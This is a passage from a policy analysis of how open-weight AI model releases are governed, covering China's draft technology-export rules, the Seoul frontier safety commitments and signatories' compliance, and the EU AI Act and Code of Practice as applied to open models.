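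The ministries propose to prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. It's unclear whether a general model that does these things well would fall under these rules. If it did, the prohibition could block an open release, because prohibited technologies can't be licensed and the automatic licence appears to be for restricted ones. But many strong coding models can write malware when asked, so a broad reading would cover far more than the ministry says it intends.

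### Where the proposal stands

The draft catalogue was open for public comment until 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by 5 December. But MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) already requires companies to register before exporting any listed technology, from the day of the announcement until the new catalogue takes effect.

The registration form mainly covers the exporter, recipient, destination, technology and its use, and expected value. The form suits a contract with a foreign customer better than a public download, which has no known recipient. The announcement doesn't require any safety test results. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

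DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 23 October. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) presents this as permission, quoting a translation in which the companies "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights. The Chinese post by Yuyuan Tantian makes the weaker claim that they completed registration and went ahead with open-sourcing and licensing. Token Runner also stresses that registering differs from getting a licence, so neither company's registration should be read as a finding that its models are safe.

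MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash the same day. That model is well under the size threshold, so MiniMax may have registered it because of its ranking or as a precaution, or may have registered other models instead.

### Will China keep favouring open releases?

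At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", wording that goes back to a national AI plan from 2017, before large language models existed. He went on to call for "security and controllability" and closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Webster therefore disagrees with some observers who took the call for openness as a decision to back open weights whatever the risk.

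There is still good evidence that open releases will continue. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also undercut American companies' expensive closed models while the United States is restricting China's access to chips. In an earlier brief for Stanford HAI, Webster and other researchers found that government support had played a substantial role in the growth of open models. The October draft included one of the mildest options for open weights that officials had discussed over the summer. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size threshold, in early November, when the registration duty was already in force.

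Yuyuan Tantian also argues that open weights help safety. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights let many more institutions look for dangers and reproduce what others find. That is true, and CAISI, for example, has tested Chinese models it downloaded. But the argument supports giving outsiders early access more than publishing the weights first.

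Alternatively, the state may be building the means to restrict open weights later. Once the catalogue is final, a new open release of a restricted model will need a licence, and the ministry could end automatic approval without designing a new system. The ministry has said it will keep adjusting the catalogue, although its example is removing outdated technologies. Yuyuan Tantian describes export management as a "national capability" to be built up, one that can identify and block particular transfers.

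In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought the alarm over the draft was overblown because of the automatic approvals, but they reported that many geopolitics specialists see it as a framework for controlling the industry in future. They also reported a third possibility, that the ministry is mainly trying to prevent foreign takeovers such as Meta's attempt to buy the Chinese start-up Manus, which Beijing blocked. The registration rules give this some support because they expressly cover cases in which a technology's owner or controller becomes foreign.

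The Chinese government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials didn't consider them an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models will change officials' minds, because anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China still faces identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so.

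That inference is reasonable but doesn't show that anyone in government assessed the models closely. It also dates from August, when the latest evidence was that K3 trailed American models by a wide margin at hacking. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, which is far better than K3 at exploiting software flaws. If cyberattacks are the likely trigger, Beijing has more reason to assess the models closely now than it had in the summer.

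Webster's view fits the October draft better than either confident prediction. The draft leaves open releases almost as easy as before, but it gives the government advance notice of them and requires a licence that the government could one day refuse.

### What this means for a developer without criteria

If the state keeps favouring openness, it will give companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba little help in deciding what is too dangerous to publish. An automatic licence is granted without anyone judging whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The developer's own decision would remain the last check before publication, and a company with no criteria would make it under commercial pressure, perhaps with a licence that looks like official approval.

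If the state begins to refuse licences, it could block some dangerous releases, but it wouldn't necessarily block the right ones. Parameter counts and general rankings are poor measures of biological or cyber risk. A small model trained on hazardous material could meet none of the three thresholds, while a large and fairly harmless one would need permission. Officials would also weigh China's technological lead and the secrecy of its data, so they might withhold a safe model or approve a risky one that mainly threatens other countries.

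A developer that had run its own tests could argue its case better, because it could show the ministry what the model can do without filters and how it compares with models already available. A developer without such tests could offer only its benchmark scores, and under the draft's ranking rule, high scores are a reason for restriction.

The exemption for technology that is already public could also encourage rushed releases. Developers gain little by hurrying while licences are automatic, but if they came to expect refusals, they would have an incentive to publish their strongest weights before the rules tightened. Later controls couldn't undo those releases. A developer with a firm release criterion would at least have its own reason to wait.

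## The Seoul commitments and their signatories that release weights

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set limits under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that Britain and South Korea had sought from them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) among the signatories, but it isn't obvious from the pledge's wording how far it restricts the release of weights.

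### What the companies promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies undertook to:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it, and explain how they chose them;
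3. explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
5. publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

The companies also agreed to assign responsibility internally, to be open about how they carried out the commitments, and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk. A company may change its approach later if it gives its reasons publicly. There is no penalty for breaking any of the commitments.

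The promise not to deploy depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself. The company should take advice from its home government and others when setting them, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. A company that set its thresholds very high could keep the promise without ever withholding a model.

### Does "deploy" cover publishing weights?

The pledge doesn't mention open weights. It refers to weights twice, both times in promises to secure unreleased weights. It also doesn't define "deploy".

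The natural reading is that publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it. The companies promised to consider foreseeable misuse, and publishing weights makes misuse easier. The word "unreleased" suggests that the drafters knew some signatories would release weights. Meta, which had just published Llama 3, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, both praised open models when they endorsed the pledge. If publishing weights didn't count as deployment, the promise not to deploy would have had almost no effect on signatories like these.

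A company could argue that it only publishes the weights and that whoever runs the model deploys it. That argument is weak because the pledge is about what the developer does with its own model, but the text doesn't rule it out.

If publication does count, the pledge is demanding. A company may publish a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold, and it can't rely on filters and account bans in that judgment because they don't cover downloaded copies. It also has to allow for techniques that people may develop years later. The pledge lets companies define thresholds partly by their safeguards, which creates a problem when a company writes a threshold for a chatbot and later publishes the model. xAI's limit on how many restricted questions Grok answers was a threshold of this kind.

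The definition of "frontier" may be a bigger loophole. The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and it doesn't specify the date of the comparison. If a company compares its model with the best available on the day of release, most open models aren't covered, since they usually trail the best closed models by some months. Mistral could have made this argument for Large 4, and xAI could make it for any Grok model it has already replaced. If the comparison is with the best models of May 2024, nearly every flagship since then is covered. The first reading seems closer to the wording, though the second would make the pledge much more useful.

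### Which open-weight developers signed

The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) named them as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to twenty. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not among the signatories.

The table lists the main signatories that have published weights, followed by the three Chinese developers that didn't sign. A date marked "by" is the date of a METR comparison that included the framework, so the company may have published the framework somewhat earlier.

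| Developer (open models) | Signed | Framework | Provisions that bear on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (Grok) | May 2024 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Protects weights from theft; no condition for publishing them |
| Meta (Llama) | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Protects weights from theft; can halt deployment |
| Google (Gemma) | May 2024 | By August 2024 | Protects weights from theft; can halt deployment |
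| Microsoft (Phi) | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Protects weights from theft; can halt deployment |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | May 2024 | 2023 | Protects weights from theft; can halt deployment |
| Cohere (Command) | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Protects weights from theft; no condition for halting deployment |
| NVIDIA (Nemotron) | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Protects weights from theft; no condition for halting deployment |
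| IBM (Granite) | May 2024 | Only a summary of its existing governance | None known |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None known | None known |
| Z.ai (GLM) | May 2024 | None of its own known | None known |
| TII (Falcon) | May 2024 | None known | None known |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None known | None known |
| 01.AI (Yi) | February 2025 | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek | No | December 2026 | Conditions for publishing weights |
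| Alibaba (Qwen) | No | None known | None known |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | No | None known | None known |

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu. All but Inflection are known for open models. A company whose business depends on open releases has more to lose by naming the point at which it would stop them, but the pattern might be a coincidence. These companies are also smaller than Google or Microsoft, and Meta wrote a framework while publishing Llama.

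Z.ai's position is slightly better than it appears in the table because it has a joint framework with Concordia AI, though it isn't known to have adopted the framework as its own policy.

### How outsiders graded the developers

METR's December 2025 comparison covers nine elements of the twelve published policies. Eleven companies described how they would secure their weights, and nine gave conditions for halting deployment. Nine had capability thresholds, but only seven committed to tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere were among the five that didn't. The omission is more serious for companies that publish weights, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it.

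None of the nine elements sets rules for publishing weights. The closest, "model weight security", covers theft, so a company that guards its weights until it publishes them can still have this element in its policy. Meta's 2025 framework went further, because Meta said it wouldn't release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold until safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta usually released its models as downloads at the time, so this commitment applied to publishing weights.

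METR records whether an element is present without judging its quality, and cautions that listing a policy is not an endorsement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the same twelve companies had committed to. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A bare mention earned 10%, and a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps earned 50%. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

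The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four dimensions, then counted the dimensions equally. xAI, for example, scored 22% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 5% for treating them and 16% for governance:

(22 + 21 + 5 + 16) ÷ 4 = 16%

xAI's 5% was the lowest score for risk treatment among the twelve companies. Risk treatment covers the safeguards a company will use and how it will check that they work, so xAI had described dangers in some detail but committed to very little that would reduce them.

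Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores are low against a benchmark that is deliberately aspirational and comes from industries with decades of practice. It may be fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%, so even Anthropic could improve a lot by adopting its peers' commitments.

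Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written in their frameworks. A company with careful private practices and a vague document would score badly, while one that made grand promises and ignored them would score well. The researchers also judged whether a commitment existed, not whether the threshold in it was sensible. And a good total doesn't mean that a company has a rule for open releases, since many of the criteria concern matters such as audits and information security. (SaferAI had also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this.)

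The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader, with 37 indicators in six areas, from tests of dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside experts the evidence on nine companies that it had collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

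| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
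| Alibaba | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework at the time | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

Whether a company signed the pledge doesn't reliably predict its grade. Z.ai signed and Alibaba didn't, yet they received the same framework grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, that grade mostly reflects Chinese regulation, because neither company had published a framework. Mistral signed and came last overall. xAI had published a framework, but its grade was only slightly better than those of two companies that had none.

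The Index can cover actual behaviour that a review of frameworks misses, including test results and safety incidents. One indicator is whether a developer prevents retraining from disabling a model's safeguards, which is directly relevant to open weights. But each expert decided how much each indicator counted and then gave a single grade for the whole area, so readers can't tell from the published grades how much this one mattered. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which is a policy position and not evidence of whether a particular release was dangerous.

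The Index also depends heavily on disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so their low grades could partly reflect secrecy rather than bad practice. The experts didn't assess Moonshot or MiniMax. DeepSeek's F predates its policy on releasing weights by six months. The next edition should probably give DeepSeek a better grade for its framework, though the experts would have to decide how much credit to give a policy that the company has since taken offline.

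### Signing and complying

Mistral and TII promised frameworks by February 2025 and do not appear to have published them. The same is true of Z.ai, unless its joint work with Concordia AI counts. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the summit began and could hardly have met the deadline, but they have had almost two years since.

xAI is a harder case because it has published several frameworks, and METR credits it with conditions for halting deployment. The experts behind the Index were less impressed. They found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which made xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". Stelling and colleagues give an awkward example: Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's February draft, and the final framework in August left those thresholds out. xAI could fairly answer that the draft applied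 only to models it had not yet begun to develop. Still, the Seoul signatories agreed that outsiders should get an explanation when a company changes its approach, and quietly dropping a threshold that a current model has passed is the kind of change that most needs one.

xAI's latest framework moves further from the pledge, because without published levels for its risk tiers, nobody outside can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Nothing in the pledge specifically requires a framework to cover the publication of weights, however. A signatory can therefore publish Grok's weights under a framework that ignores the subject and claim to have done what it promised.

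DeepSeek made no commitments at Seoul, but its December policy goes further on this point than any signatory in the table is known to have gone. The policy would still fall short of the Seoul text in one respect, because outsiders can't check which tier a model belongs in without knowing the reference models.

### Did the pledge change behaviour?

Judging by the timing, the pledge probably led several companies to write frameworks. METR compared three companies' policies in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025, just after the deadline. xAI published its draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

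Some of this would have happened anyway, since Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already mentioned officials' request that companies publish safety policies. Much of the pressure now comes from laws. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. To the pledge's credit, that law might not have taken this form without existing frameworks to build on. But fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to keep those rules vague.

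What the signatories wrote varied in quality from the start. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the first sixteen signatories just after the Paris deadline and found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early forum post, had welcomed the pledge but raised the concern that people would notice only which companies had safety plans, and would ignore what the plans contained and whether the companies followed them. That concern looks justified, because METR's list, though useful, is easy to read as a list of responsible companies.

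Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have some of the most detailed frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have recently weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach, but its promise not to deploy has no exception for cases where a rival goes ahead.

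The evidence that the pledge changed how signatories release open weights is weak. No signatory in the table is known to have withheld a model's weights because the model crossed a threshold the company had set under the pledge. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 without safety results, and Mistral released Large 4 without stating what would have stopped the release. MiniMax is holding back M4's weights until it finishes safety evaluations, which looks more like what the signatories promised, but it isn't known to have linked the delay to the pledge. Two of the clearest precautions of 2026, DeepSeek's tiers and Moonshot's cuts to its hacking data, came from companies that never signed.

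The pledge could still have influenced them indirectly. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, endorsed the commitments in 2024, and his organisation later co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines. DeepSeek also rules out any release whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable, which is close to what the Seoul signatories promised. The same ideas were circulating in many other documents by then, so this isn't proof. But it is more plausible that the commitments led to an actual limit on publishing weights in this way than through anything the signatories in the table have done.

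## How the EU AI Act applies to open models from Mistral and Chinese labs

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the EU's AI Act carries penalties. It applies to Mistral and to Chinese and American developers that offer models in Europe. The Act requires the developer of a very capable model to assess and reduce the severe risks the model creates, even if anyone can download the weights for free. But it does not set a level of ability above which weights must stay private. Each developer has to decide where that level is and justify the decision to the European Commission, which enforces these rules, and the public may see very little of the reasoning.

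### Basic duties and the open-source exemption

The basic duties cover all general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This threshold is low enough that even Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters and about 36 trillion tokens of training data, just exceeds it.

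The Act calls the company that puts a model on the market its provider. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
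- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

The Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from preparing the documentation, giving information to other companies and appointing a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because published weights reveal little about the data behind them. The European Open Source AI Index found no information on the training data for Mistral Large 3, which came out after these two duties took effect. Unless Mistral published a summary that the Index missed, it hasn't met the summary requirement.

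The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for severe risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and prepare all the documentation the Act requires.

This cut-off makes sense. The open-source exemption is based on the idea that developers who publish the weights, architecture and instructions have already been transparent, so they need less paperwork. But transparency doesn't make a dangerous model safe, and publishing the weights of a model that can plan a cyberattack may well make an attack more likely.

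### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission accepts licences that require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on similar terms. It also accepts proportionate bans on uses that would seriously threaten public safety. A developer may verify people's identities before they download the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

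The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, require another licence above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Charging for the model indirectly also rules out the exemption, but selling optional support or a premium version alongside a free download does not.

| Licence | Terms that matter here | Likely result |
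|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek's models, GLM-5) | Keep the copyright notice | Qualifies |
| Grok 2.5 | No training of other general-purpose models; extra rules for commercial users; xAI can revoke it | Doesn't qualify |
| Kimi K3 | Some companies that sell access need a separate agreement; very large products must show Moonshot's branding | Doesn't qualify |

The MIT licence clearly qualifies, but the developer must also publish the model's architecture and explain what the model can and can't do. xAI's ban on making biological weapons with Grok 2.5 would be acceptable by itself. Its ban on training other models is different, because it restricts a lawful use and mainly protects xAI from competitors.

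Moonshot's branding rule for Kimi K3 might be acceptable as a way of giving credit. But the separate agreement for companies that sell access is almost identical to the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. Mistral's licence for Large 4 has the same problem, so two of the best-known "open" releases of 2026 probably don't count as open source under EU law.

Failing the licence test has modest consequences. The developer must write documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. These duties apply to models with systemic risk whatever their licence, so for the largest models, training compute matters far more than the licence.

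### Working out the 10^25 threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. For a language model, a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Most large open models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of them at each step. The Commission's general rule is to count the operations the developer actually performed, so for these models it is reasonable to use only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

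6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters instead would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model and adds up the computing. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so R1's total is the figure above plus the computing used for its later training. That later training would have needed twice as much computing as V3 to reach the threshold, which is very unlikely. R1 therefore probably fell outside the presumption, even though it matched OpenAI's o1. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it has to notice the model and justify the designation.

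Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, is probably on the other side of the line. The "A95B" in its full name indicates 95 billion active parameters. The number of training tokens isn't known, but the threshold would be at:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 17.5 trillion tokens

Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 a year earlier. If it used the same amount again, Qwen3.8-Max took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice the threshold. (The true figure could be quite different, since Alibaba may have changed its training methods.)

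If a developer publishes neither number, outsiders might try to estimate training compute from the hardware, but a developer that withholds its token count usually withholds its chip-hours too. The estimate multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. The Commission gives an example in which an NVIDIA H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at 50% of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations.

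A developer that keeps a model's training compute secret from the public must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It should estimate the compute before the main training run begins, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. The notification must give the number of operations and explain how the developer estimated it. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model without a notification and fine the company. A researcher or start-up wanting to build on the model may therefore not know which rules apply, even though the Commission may know.

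### Arguing that a model isn't advanced enough

A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to persuade the European Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced. The developer has to provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk.

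This option could matter a lot to open-weight developers, since their models usually trail the best closed ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. But a company would have to tell the Commission that its model is unremarkable while telling customers the opposite, and the Commission can compare the two claims. Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.8-Max, for example, compares it favourably with leading American models.

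Many people think the threshold is out of date. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice had expected it to affect only about 5 to 15 companies, but in July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, and it doesn't appear to have made one since.

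Simply raising the EU's compute threshold would be a mistake for open models. China's draft export rules use 10^26, and if the EU did the same, Qwen3.8-Max would probably no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, although it outscored leading closed models on some coding tests. A compute threshold also misses small models distilled from larger ones, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. A test based on dangerous abilities would be harder to run but much closer to what matters once the weights are public.

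### Who answers for a model made outside the EU

The Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission, this includes companies that upload a model to a public site for download in the EU, even for free, as long as they do so as part of a commercial activity. The model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the site that stores it, so DeepSeek is responsible for the models it uploads to Hugging Face.

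The original developer also remains responsible for the model if a European company runs the unmodified weights on its own servers, though that company may have duties for the product it builds, such as a chatbot. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, however, the European company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. A start-up in that position could owe documentation for a model it didn't train and, if the model had systemic risk, a full risk assessment that it could hardly carry out.

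A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels.

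The rule of thumb misses the most important modification for open weights, the removal of a model's refusals, because this can be done with a tiny fraction of the original computing. The Commission could still argue that whoever removed them had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, which is the principle behind the rule. But the guidelines give that person little warning, and someone who uploads such a model anonymously won't write a risk assessment anyway.

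Responsibility therefore stays with the original developer. The Commission's reasoning supports this, because it shifts responsibility for very large modifications to whoever makes them only because the original developer can't reasonably foresee their effects. Developers can easily foresee that people will remove a model's refusals, so they should include this in their risk assessment before they publish the model.

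### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for systemic risk in a few broad phrases. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and signing it is voluntary.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Mistral signed all three chapters and xAI signed only the one on safety and security. TechInformed reported that xAI criticized the other two chapters for "overreach". No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. Meta is not on it either, and Davies noted that it refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation.

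A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act. DeepSeek or Alibaba would have to show the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and could expect more requests for information. DeepSeek's December policy would give it a good start, because the policy's four domains and their definitions are very similar to the Code's, although the Code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons.

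The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies without systemic-risk models may also sign the safety chapter, so Mistral's signature doesn't show that any of its models has systemic risk. Mistral doesn't seem to have said publicly whether Large 4 crosses the threshold.

### How the Code's safety chapter treats open weights

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice* requires signatories to write a safety framework for models with systemic risk (Zacherl (2025), an unofficial copy hosted by one of the chapter's vice-chairs). The framework must set measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin for error, and it must report its reasoning to the AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market.

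This comes close to requiring a release criterion by law. Its weakness is that each company writes its own tiers, and outsiders may never see them. The AI Office gets the full framework, but the company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral's lack of a public framework is therefore not evidence that it has broken the Code. Likewise, xAI can omit the levels of its risk tiers from its public framework, but it shouldn't be able to omit them from the version it gives the AI Office.

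Several parts of the chapter bear directly on publishing weights:

- **Safeguards.** They must be robust enough for the way the company releases the model, including against people who retrain it. The Code suggests withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard.
- **Testing.** Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. For an open model, those people can retrain it, so the company should too.
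- **Time.** The Code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests. Mistral published Large 4 after a preview of about 17, although some testers may have started earlier.
- **Outside evaluators.** After release, a company must give enough independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing weights is one accepted way to do this, but the ordinary download of a model trained to refuse wouldn't normally be that version.

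If Mistral Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk under the AI Act, Mistral's published refusal rates wouldn't satisfy the Act's testing provisions, because they don't show how the model behaves after retraining. Mistral may have given the AI Office better evidence privately.

The Code also limits arguments from marginal risk. A company can skip some of the work if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". If the reference model came out after the Code, it must have gone through a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. As in METR's draft framework, the company must also know the reference model well. Mistral therefore can't use a new Chinese model that scores higher than Large 4 as its reference model unless the Chinese developer has completed the assessment, sent the report to the AI Office and shared a great deal of information.

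### The security exemption

The Code requires signatories to protect their model weights against hackers, thieves and disloyal staff. A rival's open release can remove this duty, because a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one model that anyone can download. A model with equal capabilities is not exempt. The duty also ends when the company publishes the weights itself.

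The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than one anyone can download for free. Mistral could probably have used it for Large 4 before release, since Mistral's own model card placed Large 4 behind the leading Chinese models. xAI could probably use it for Grok 3.

But the wording refers to "capabilities" in general, so it is unclear how to treat a model that is weaker overall but stronger at something dangerous, such as a mediocre general model that is unusually good at designing proteins. It would be safer to require the model to be inferior in each area of serious risk, much as DeepSeek assigns its tiers separately. Signatories are asked to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which supports this stricter reading.

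The exemption covers only the security requirements. A company that uses it still has to test the model for dangerous abilities, decide whether the risk is acceptable and report incidents. Under the Code, a model weaker than the best open one isn't automatically safe to publish, whereas DeepSeek would put it in its least restrictive tier.

### Duties that continue after people have the weights

The Act expects developers to manage systemic risk for as long as a model is in use. An obvious objection is that they can't do this for copies on other people's computers. How far that is true varies from one duty to the next:

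| Duty | What the developer can do about downloaded copies |
|---|---|
| Keep the risk assessment current | Almost everything, using new tests and research |
| Monitor the model's use | Watch public forums, code sites and known malware, but not private use |
| Report serious incidents | Report those it hears about |
| Add safeguards as risks grow | Offer a safer version, which people can ignore |
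| Withdraw or recall the model | Delete its own files and ask others to do the same |

Under the Code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company that hosts its model may learn this from its own logs, but one that has published the weights may learn it only from news reports, or not at all.

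The monitoring duty also has a gap, because it ends when the developer retires the model from the market. A developer could delete an old model from its official page and stop monitoring it while thousands of people kept using their copies.

The objection is right that developers can't recall open weights, and mostly right that they can't add new safeguards after release, but that doesn't mean the EU should excuse them from these duties. A company that can't correct a mistake later needs to be more certain before it acts. The Code already supports this, because its safety margin has to allow for people bypassing safeguards and for a model becoming more capable after the assessment. That margin should be much wider for a downloadable model than for a hosted one. The Code doesn't say this explicitly, though it would have been one of the most useful additions.

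Withdrawing a model can still help. European banks, hospitals and hosting companies would probably obey an order to stop using it. Removing a model the size of Kimi K3 from commercial hosts would cut off many users, including some who mean harm, but not a capable group that had kept a copy.

### Older models

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the EU market, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, into compliance. The European Commission doesn't expect companies to retrain old models when that would be impossible or disproportionately difficult.

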